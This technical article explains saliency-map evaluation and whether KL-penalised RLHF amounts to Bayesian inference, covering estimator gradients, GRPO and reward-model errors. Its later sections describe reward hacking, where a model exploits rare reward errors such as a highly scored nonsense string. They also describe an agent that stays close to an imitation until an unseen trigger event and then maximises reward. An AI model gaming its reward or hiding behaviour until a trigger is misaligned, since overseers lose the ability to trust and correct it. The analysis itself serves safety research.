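$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

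With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give 92%. But the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for ten pixels, which makes a blind search over a whole watermark impractical. An engineer who already suspects the watermark can test it directly by removing it.

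### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Networks often learn shortcuts, such as classifying an X-ray by the scanner that took it rather than by the bone it shows. Engineers hope that saliency maps will reveal shortcuts they didn't know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by training networks to use a known shortcut. They took hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

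To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if it switched more than 85% of those pictures to the class associated with the cue. The comparison networks switched less than 10% of the time.

When the researchers knew what to look for, the maps revealed visible cues such as the tag. They worked less well for the blurred background, which has no obvious location. Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without one, and on those pictures the maps gave no conclusive sign that the network was relying on a shortcut. The maps also sometimes marked the cue for networks that didn't rely on it.

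A study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, gave a similar result. Participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation (including SmoothGrad), and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use. When they weren't warned about possible shortcuts, none of the explanations helped them detect that a model relied on a shortcut. When they were warned, only the explanation that measures how much a model depends on user-defined concepts helped, and only when the shortcut was a visible cue.

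*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective even when the user doesn't know the cue. This need not contradict the study with people, since an explanation can contain a usable signal that people miss.

In the 2022 experiments, maps worked only when the user knew the cue and the cue was visible. In those cases, the user can measure the model's reliance directly without a map, as the researchers did, by adding the cue and counting how many predictions change. A map is still useful if the cue is hard to add or remove, or as a quick way to narrow the search.

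Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for the false alarms in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. The first network used the watermark as a shortcut. Its AUROC fell from 0.92 on pictures like those it was trained on to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

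They then measured how much importance five methods, including integrated gradients and LRP, assigned to the watermarked area. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had indicated the animal during training explained at most 3%. The maps marked the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks, and they again resembled the output of an edge detector.

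This weakens a well-known example of LRP's success, in which earlier researchers used it to show that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The classifier may well have done so, but Clark and colleagues found that the same LRP settings would probably have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had ignored it.

Their result has limits. They used absolute values, the condition under which integrated gradients had looked worst in 2018, and they did not test plain gradients or Grad-CAM. A map that marks the watermark also isn't always wrong. The score of the network trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had one, so the watermark did affect its output. A map could correctly show this effect and still not help an engineer who needs to know whether the network had learned a shortcut.

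In user studies reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), saliency maps were enough for people to identify biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. Fel considers two explanations. One is that networks use strategies too unlike human ones. The other is that a map shows where in an image a network responded, but not what it responded to there. If a map highlights a dog's ear, the network could have responded to the ear's shape, its texture or its outline against the background. The second explanation fits the watermark experiments.

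### Locating disease on medical images

Clinicians can at least check whether a map points to the right place. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and a separate group outlined it again to show how well people agree. The study measured how much the marked area overlapped with the reference and whether the most important point fell inside it. It counted only the X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding.

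Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average its overlap was 27% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and the point it marked as most important was right 29% less often. Its overlap was 76% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Grad-CAM did worst relative to the radiologists on small findings and complicated shapes, as one would expect from a method that cannot show anything finer than one cell of a coarse grid.

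The network was excellent at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.97, but the map's most important point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the error came from the map or the model. If the network detected a disease from the tube used to treat it, a faithful map would mark the tube and score badly. This problem led Sundararajan and colleagues to give up on such tests, and comparing maps with radiologists doesn't solve it.

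The results are still useful to a clinic that only needs to locate a lesion, because the cause of the error doesn't matter for that purpose. They are much weaker evidence of whether the network had good reasons for its diagnosis.

### Measuring faithfulness

Saliency methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5. They conclude that every method makes assumptions and propose that researchers report the choices behind each map, such as the baseline, the path and the way of removing features. Reporting these choices would make the disagreements easier to understand, but it wouldn't show which map to believe.

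Deletion tests try to answer that by removing the most important parts of a picture first and recording how quickly the model loses confidence. The occlusion test that Binder and colleagues used is one example. The result depends on what the tester puts in place of the missing parts. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this for seven methods on a transformer, a kind of network that divides a picture into patches and learns how much attention each should pay to the others. Their network classified breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They replaced patches with black, with white or with the darkest value in the scan, or they blocked the network from attending to them at all. The table gives the average confidence during deletion, so a lower number is better:

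| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value | White | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first. It did slightly worse than a random order when parts of the scan were covered with black patches, but clearly better when they were removed by blocking attention. Black patches probably make the scan so unlike the training data that the network's confidence drops whichever parts are covered. Blocking attention avoids this, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled of the four removal methods.

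They emphasise that the ranking changes with the method of removal, but in the table Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention with gradients, came out ahead every time. The differences between those two were within the margin of error. The test can apparently separate better methods from worse ones if the tester removes patches in a sensible way. However, the network was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the study covered one task.

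On a scan of a malignant lesion, all the maps computed for the malignant diagnosis highlighted the lesion, although the methods' deletion scores differed widely. A radiologist could not have told from the highlighted lesion which method best matched what the network was using.

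## Is fine-tuning with a KL penalty Bayesian inference?

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty is Bayesian inference in the sense that the best model it could produce is a Bayesian posterior, with the original language model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) proved this in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Their proof is correct, and it avoids the undefined divergence found in the theory of dropout. But real training often stops well short of that posterior, and a popular implementation of the penalty leads to a different distribution.

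### The RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that already writes fluently. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer $x$ a score $r(x)$. For each pair, the reward model's loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x_{\text{chosen}})}\right),$$

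which is low when the chosen answer gets the higher score. With this loss, the difference between two scores estimates the log odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time.

Engineers then train the language model to write answers that score well. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to an answer, and $\pi(x)$ the probability under the model in training. Training maximises

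$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

the average reward minus a cost for moving away from the reference model, with $\beta$ as the price. Without the penalty, the best model would give only the highest-scoring answer, even if that answer scored well because of an error in the reward model.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1. The reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Leaving the model unchanged gives an objective of 0.10. A model that always answers B gets a reward of 1 but has a KL penalty of 0.5 × log 10 = 1.15, for a total of −0.15. The objective is highest, at 0.25, when the model answers B with probability 0.45.

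### Why the optimum is a posterior

Writing out the KL divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}.$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator don't add up to one. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a distribution:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

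$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the one best model. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.9 and B gets 0.1 × $e^2$ = 0.739. B's probability is therefore 0.739 / 1.639 = 0.45.

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with $\pi_0(x)$ as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues interpret the likelihood as the probability that an answer is "optimal". Because a probability cannot exceed one, every reward must be zero or negative. Subtracting a constant from all the rewards can ensure this without changing $\pi^*$, since the rescaling cancels the constant. In the example, subtracting 1 gives B a probability of 1 of being optimal and A a probability of $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. Bayes' rule then gives B a posterior probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.135), which is 0.45 again.

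Dividing $J(\pi)$ by $\beta$ gives the average log likelihood minus the divergence from the prior. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation for dropout used the same objective with the sign reversed and network weights in place of texts. The language-model version works better because a language model gives every possible next word a nonzero probability, so computing the divergence never requires dividing by zero. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior may still be a distribution that no network of the given size can represent. Training would then at best approximate it.

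They presented the result as a derivation of the penalty from first principles. Korbak put it more strongly in a blog post about the paper, arguing that the penalty is principled and not a hack. The paper also suggests that RLHF works because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises a reward. Its evidence is that training on reward alone ruins a model's fluency and variety, while a method called generative distributional control does about as well as RLHF by minimising a divergence that cannot be written as a reinforcement learning objective.

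That argument is weaker now than in 2022. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to help the models learn. The rewards for these models came mostly from automatic checks of the answer, not from a reward model, so the argument may still hold for rewards learned from human preferences.

Korbak and colleagues also pointed out a practical advantage of the Bayesian view. It separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it, so an engineer can ask whether the target was wrong or whether training failed to reach it, and both questions arise under their own theory.

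### How strong is the evidence?

Korbak and colleagues mention other ways to turn a reward into evidence besides taking its exponential. If the only requirement is that a chatbot never curse, an engineer can give every text with a curse zero probability and rescale the rest. This is ordinary conditioning on the fact that the text contains no curse, and it doesn't use $\beta$.

$\beta$ determines how much weight a reward model's score gets as evidence. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the likelihood is $e^{r}$ raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent observations had given the same result. But there was only one score, and Bayes' rule doesn't allow it to be counted ten times. In the two-answer example, A's chance of being optimal is 13.5% only because $\beta$ was set to 0.5. With $\beta$ at 1, it would be 37%, and B's posterior probability would be 0.23 instead of 0.45. Korbak and colleagues concede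 that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on such settings.

Developers sometimes also replace the reference model during training with the latest version of the model being trained. Suppose they do this when training has raised the probability of B to 0.45. Further training with the same reward and the same $\beta$ would then raise it to 0.86, the same value as training with a $\beta$ of 0.25 from the start. In Bayesian terms, the further training counts the same evidence a second time.

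Statisticians sometimes reweight evidence on purpose, so none of this makes the method illegitimate. But the engineer chooses the size of the update, and calling the result a posterior gives no extra reason to think that size is right.

### Does training reach the posterior?

The posterior is where training would end if it reached the optimum, and the values of $\beta$ in use often put it far from the reference model, where training starts. Researchers training models on mathematics commonly give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a right answer then has a likelihood $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times that of a wrong one. If the reference model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, the posterior gets it wrong about once in 50 million attempts. If a trained model still makes mistakes on such problems, its training stopped long before reaching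 the posterior.

In early RLHF systems, the target distribution also changed during training. According to The RLHF Book, developers first used a feedback controller, which raised or lowered $\beta$ to keep the KL divergence near a chosen value, and later switched to a small fixed $\beta$. A run with the controller could still end at a posterior, but the controller would have given the evidence whatever weight produced the chosen divergence.

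Korbak and colleagues name a regularity that their theory doesn't yet explain. In RLHF experiments, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference model. The posteriors themselves can produce this pattern. If rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the posterior for any $\beta$ has an average reward that is higher by exactly

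$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

So a model that passed through the posteriors for smaller and smaller $\beta$ during training would show the observed relationship. But the proof covers only the end of training, so it gives no reason to expect a model to pass through those posteriors on the way.

### Models that act

The proof assumes that the model writes the entire text. An agent that searches the web or runs code also receives text that it didn't write, and the posterior can then be a distribution that no agent could achieve.

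Suppose an agent can take a safe action, which always earns a reward of 1, or gamble, which earns 3 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The reference model chooses each half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The gamble earns only 0.75 on average, so training with the KL penalty favours the safe action, giving it a probability of 0.62. The Bayesian posterior instead gives the gamble a probability of 0.93, because a reward of 3 has a likelihood of $e^6$, about 403 times that of no reward. In the posterior the gamble also succeeds 99% of the time, since conditioning on a good outcome changes the odds of success, which the agent does not control, as well as its choice of action.

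Training here is still variational inference, but over a family of distributions that doesn't contain the posterior, as with dropout. The agent behaves better than the posterior would in this case, so the mismatch is a problem for the Bayesian description but not for the training.

Another difficulty is that an agent's actions affect what it observes later, so it may need to try something unpromising to learn from it. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that, for this reason, the usual way of treating reinforcement learning as inference can do badly on very basic problems, and that a small modification provably does well. This matters for agents that must explore an unfamiliar environment, but much less for a chatbot that writes one answer and receives one score.

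### The 2022 dispute

Researchers debated the proof's significance in the comments on Korbak's blog post. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, broadly agreed with the post and valued its distinction between choosing a target and reaching it. But he doubted that developers should want this target. He wrote that in practice they should often want the model to converge on the single output that looks best. A developer who needs ten varied answers could reward variety directly, and staying close to web text seemed to him "more of a hack". He used a KL penalty because it keeps the model exploring and makes it change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up.

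Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, disagreed. He doubted that people could ever give good feedback on something as complex as whether a model is telling the truth, and he saw closeness to existing text as an important protection against bad feedback. For models meant to predict the world, he also thought it very important that the trained model correspond to the original one conditioned on something, which is the interpretation Korbak's result provides.

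Jacob Hilton, who studied how models exploit flaws in reward models, cared less about which theory was right. Training at the time changed a model only a little, so he expected any method to work if it raised the reward reasonably well and controlled how much the model changed. The usual algorithm, PPO, already limits the size of each update, and he thought developers who tuned it properly could remove the KL penalty. Korbak replied that such limits, and stopping early, are implicit KL penalties and can still be seen as updating a prior. This reply reconciles the Bayesian view with Hilton's example but makes the view less informative, because an implicit penalty doesn't specify which posterior the model is approaching.

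Korbak attributed much of the disagreement to some people wanting a language model to be a decision-maker and others wanting it to model a distribution over texts. The proof cannot settle which it should be, because nearly any model is the posterior for some reward. If a model $\pi$ gives every text a nonzero probability, it is the posterior for the reward $\beta\log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$. The more important question is whether a particular posterior is a good one. Hubinger's case depends on people giving unreliable feedback and Christiano's on developers being able to write rewards that capture what they want, and the proof establishes neither premise.

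### Two estimates of the same divergence

All of this assumes that the software actually computes the gradient of $J$. It cannot do so exactly, because the divergence is a sum over every possible text. Engineers instead sample answers from the model in training and estimate the divergence from those. With $\rho = \pi_0(x)/\pi(x)$ for a sampled answer, the two most common estimates are

$$\mathrm{K1} = -\log\rho, \qquad \mathrm{K3} = \rho - 1 - \log\rho.$$

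K1 is the quantity that the KL divergence averages. K3 adds $\rho - 1$ to K1. This term averages to zero, so both estimates are unbiased, meaning each averages to the true divergence over many samples. Suppose training has brought both answers in the example to a probability of 0.5.

| Sampled answer | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.59 | 0.21 |
| B | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.51 |

K3 is never negative and varies much less from sample to sample, so it is usually the better way to measure the divergence. But training needs the gradient of the divergence, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that an unbiased estimate of a divergence can have the wrong gradient.

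Changing the model's weights changes the average of an estimate $K$ in two ways. It changes the value of $K$ for each answer, and it changes how often the model gives each answer. The full gradient needs both parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[K] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla K] + \mathbb{E}[K\,\nabla\log\pi(x)].$$

Some engineers add the estimate to the loss and let the software differentiate it, which gives only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla K]$ because the software treats the sampled answers as fixed. Others subtract it from the reward, which gives only $\mathbb{E}[K\,\nabla\log\pi(x)]$ because reinforcement learning works by making high-reward answers more frequent.

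For K1, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla K]$ is zero. The reference model's probabilities don't change, so $\nabla\mathrm{K1}$ is just $\nabla\log\pi(x)$, which averages to zero because the probabilities add up to one. K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but doesn't move the policy towards the reference model on average. K1 in the reward gives the whole gradient.

K3 needs both parts because, in the loss alone, it gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence with the two models swapped. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses "reverse KL" for the intended penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, while Tang and Munos use it for the swapped one.

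The swapped penalty comes entirely from the term $\rho - 1$, which is there only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number $\lambda$ would leave the divergence estimate unbiased. But with K3 in the loss, setting $\lambda$ to 2 would double the pull towards the reference model, and setting it to 0 would remove the pull. Tang and Munos therefore call the restraint that K3 provides incidental and the practice a bug. They contrast this with the view of Yifan Zhang and colleagues, who noticed the same swap in a concurrent paper but discussed it as a matter of design.

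An estimate can also be biased and still have the right gradient. The squared estimate, $\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$, averages 0.73 in the example when the true divergence is 0.51, but differentiating it gives exactly the same gradient as using K1 in the reward. So an engineer cannot choose a training penalty by how accurately it estimates the divergence.

### Where each penalty leads

The table shows the effect of each choice in the two-answer example. The pull is the gradient of the penalty with respect to B's log odds when both answers have probability 0.5. It has to be multiplied by $\beta$, which is 0.5, and the reward pushes in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.25.

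| Penalty | Average pull at 0.5 | Where B ends up |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.15 | Tends to 1 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Tends to 1 |

Only K1 in the reward leads to the Bayesian posterior. The 0.59 comes from a formula that Tang and Munos give for the optimum under the swapped divergence,

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(x)}{\lambda^* - r(x)},$$

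where $\lambda^*$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Here it is 1.085, so B gets 0.05 / 0.085. This is a perfectly good distribution that also balances reward against closeness to the reference model, but it has no exponential of the reward and isn't the posterior in Korbak and colleagues' proof.

K3 in the loss doesn't always restrain the model less than the intended penalty. The table gives B's final probability for three values of $\beta$:

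| $\beta$ | Intended optimum | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.121 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 |

With a strong penalty, the model stays so close to the reference model that the KL divergence is nearly the same in both directions. With a weak penalty, using K3 in the loss leaves A with a 9% probability, while the intended optimum gives it a probability close to zero.

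Subtracting K3 from the reward is worse than using a weak penalty, because it can push the model away from the answer that the reference model prefers. K3 is large when the model gives an answer much less probability than the reference model does. In the example, when the model gives B a probability of 0.8, K3 is 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B, so subtracting it lowers A's reward more than B's, even though the reference model prefers A. The penalty starts to favor B when B's probability reaches about 0.73.

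### Experiments with the four configurations

K3 is often used in the loss. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, made this popular, and Tang and Munos found similar code in several open-source projects. They first tested its effect on problems with 100 possible answers, where they could compute the intended optimum. With a correct gradient, the trained distribution got closer to that optimum as they used more samples per step. With K3 in the loss, it stopped getting closer before reaching that optimum and instead approached the optimum for the swapped divergence.

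They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave nearly the same reward for a given divergence from the reference model. Tang and Munos suggest that this is because the model stayed in the region where the direction of the divergence hardly matters. With K1 in the loss, the model diverged the most for a given reward, whatever the value of $\beta$, as expected of a penalty with no effect.

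The choice mattered in another experiment, which trained the 8-billion-parameter model only to reduce its divergence from a 70-billion-parameter reference model. The divergence was large at the start. The correct gradient reduced it steadily, while using K3 in the loss reduced it only slightly.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared all four configurations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They then took the models that had trained stably and tested them on further mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

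| Configuration | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at some values of $\beta$ for Qwen and all but one for Llama |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

K1 in the loss was unstable, which is a little surprising because in theory it should do the same as no penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra noise caused the instability. The popular configuration, K3 in the loss, trained stably despite its bias, probably because it still minimises, at each word, a divergence that is zero only when the two models agree.

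K1 in the reward gave better final models than K3 in the loss on all the tests. With $\beta$ at 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on the science questions. Llama's were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on science. Using K3 in both the loss and the reward, which restores the full gradient, also gave better results than using it in the loss alone. Shah and colleagues recommend that developers use correct gradients by default.

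The comparison doesn't show that K1 in the reward did better because its gradient is correct. The same $\beta$ can restrain a model by different amounts under the two penalties, and a larger $\beta$ generally gave worse models in these experiments, so K1 in the reward might have done better partly because it restrained the model less. In the two-answer example, K3 in the loss restrains the model more when $\beta$ is small. Shah and colleagues also measured a lower $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ with K3 in the loss, but they say their measurements don't explain the difference in performance. Tang and Munos compared models at equal divergence, which is the fairer test, and found little difference, though they used a much smaller $\beta$ and didn't include the science questions.

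Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows that the correct objective may matter little for performance. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, and it did best with no KL penalty. A penalty did help when training used answers from older versions of the model, as large training runs often do to save time. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized such training when it was otherwise unstable. None of the four configurations gives an unbiased gradient in that setting, so the benefit cannot depend on exact variational inference.

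### Long answers and group comparisons

The two-answer example treats each answer as a single choice, but a language model chooses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most software computes a penalty for each token and adds them up. Tang and Munos point out that this leaves out part of the gradient even if each penalty is correct, because an early token also changes which tokens come later. An opening phrase may be quite likely under the reference model and still lead to sentences that the reference model would almost never write. The usual loss doesn't adjust the opening's probability to account for the penalties on those later sentences. In the experiment with the 70-billion-parameter model, accounting for them reduced the divergence faster.

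Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found a further departure from the textbook objective. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the group is large, this amounts to maximising

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

instead of $p$, the probability of a right answer. This quantity rises ever more steeply as $p$ approaches 1, and its slope grows faster than that of the KL penalty. In the two-answer example, even an exact penalty with $\beta$ at 0.5 would no longer hold B at 0.45, and the optimum would be 1. Real groups are small, and a group in which every answer is right teaches the model nothing, so training would stop somewhat short of that. It would still not be approaching the posterior.

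This also complicates the advice to subtract K1 from the reward. In GRPO, doing so changes the average that the method subtracts and the standard deviation it divides by, and Yao and colleagues report that training collapsed. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiments by using a method that subtracts an average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues instead add the penalty after the division and penalize each token for the later divergence it leads to. In their main mathematics test, a model trained this way was more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts than models trained with the usual penalty, and it stayed closer to the reference model.

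## What does a KL penalty protect against in practice?

A KL penalty can limit the damage from modest errors in a reward, but it may not stop a model from exploiting a rare error that gives a very high score. It can also slow a model's collapse onto a few answers, though it doesn't reliably prevent it. Developers usually justify the penalty by these two protections. Each has a supporting theorem, but real training may not meet the theorem's conditions.

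### Errors in the reward

A reward model is most reliable on text similar to the text in its human comparison data, and developers use the penalty to keep the trained model's output close to that text. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as a model moves away from such text. They built one reward to serve as the true reward and a simpler one that closely agreed with it on the reference model's answers, then trained a model on the simpler one. As the model diverged further from the reference model, the true reward first rose and then fell.

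This is good evidence for limiting the divergence, but a small divergence can still leave room for a serious error. Suppose the reference model writes a certain string of nonsense once in a million answers, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1,000 while everything else scores 0. Raising the string's probability to 1% gives a divergence of

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08$$

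nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The average reward rises by 10. For the optimum to hold the string at 1% or less, $\beta$ would have to be at least 108, more than 100 times the largest value that Shah and colleagues tried. With a penalty that strong, one point of ordinary reward would change the odds between two answers by less than 1%.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$. For any heavy-tailed reward, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, such a model may be no better than the reference model.

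The proof raises the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, and then lets $t$ grow. The table gives the resulting divergence in nats for $c = 10$. The reference model's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | Heavy tail | Light tail |
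|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to achieve the gain falls to nearly zero as the threshold rises, while with the light tail it stays at about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that for light-tailed rewards, limiting the divergence also limits the average reward.

A heavy tail also undermines the Bayesian account of the penalty, because it makes the posterior's normalizing constant $Z$ infinite for every $\beta$. Real models have a maximum answer length, so the number of possible answers is finite and $Z$ is too, but a few extreme scores could still account for most of it.

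The theorem shows that these bad models exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might still improve the answers. They are more worried about systems that hold the divergence at a fixed value, as early RLHF systems did with a feedback controller.

Light tails lead to a much better result if the errors are also independent of quality. Write the reward as $r = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ is the error. The posterior's exponential then splits into two factors:

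$$e^{r/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

Because $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor doesn't change which levels of quality are more likely under the posterior, so the optimum has the same average quality as it would with a perfect reward. Kwa and colleagues state that this average grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, if quality has no upper limit.

### Are real reward models light-tailed?

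Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random text roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails. The larger model's scores on a chat model's answers did too, but its scores on random text were harder to classify. The researchers also ran an automated search for strings that the larger model would score highly. A chat model that used the best string in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from its original version, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

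That is far from the nonsense string with a reward of 1,000. But the search covered a tiny share of all possible strings, and results from two early open reward models are weak evidence about later ones.

Light tails also don't explain Gao's result, because the true reward should not have fallen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depended on quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact except when quality is between −1 and 1, where it has an error with a standard deviation of 2. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest scores still go to mediocre answers with large positive errors. Weakening the penalty therefore never raises the average quality much above 1.

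Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked despite errors in its rewards. This seems right, because their theorem showing that the penalty can work requires those errors to be independent of true utility, and they think this is not the case for real reward models.

A different penalty deals better with the nonsense string. Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024 to penalise the chi-squared divergence,

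$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \frac{(\pi(x)-\pi_0(x))^2}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

Raising the string's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100, compared with a KL divergence of 0.08. The average reward cannot rise by more than the reward's standard deviation under the reference model times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. In the example that standard deviation is about 1, so the limit is 10, equal to the gain. The limit also holds for heavy-tailed rewards if their variance is finite. The drawback is that a chi-squared penalty penalizes a rare correct answer as much as a rare string of nonsense, so a strong one would also hold back a model that was learning to solve problems it had almost never solved before.

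### Closeness to an imitation

A reference model mostly imitates the people who wrote its training text, and developers may trust those people rather than the imitation. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a trained model can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the people. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitation takes it 1% of the time because it hasn't seen enough data to rule it out. A trained model that behaves exactly like the imitation has zero KL divergence from it, while the people's divergence from it is 0.01. But the trained model's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do.

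Cohen and colleagues also proved a result about an idealised imitator that assigns a prior probability to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with shorter programs getting higher probabilities. Any hypothesis that fits the data so far can be modified by adding a clause to its program under which, after some event that has never happened, the person does whatever maximises the reward. The new hypothesis makes the same predictions as the old one until the event occurs, so the data cannot count against it. If the clause adds 20 bits to the program, the new hypothesis has about a millionth of the old one's weight.

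An agent can wait for a simple event that hasn't happened yet and maximise its reward from then on, for a total KL penalty of about 14 nats, even if no person would ever behave that way. More training data raises this penalty extremely slowly, because there is nearly always such an event.

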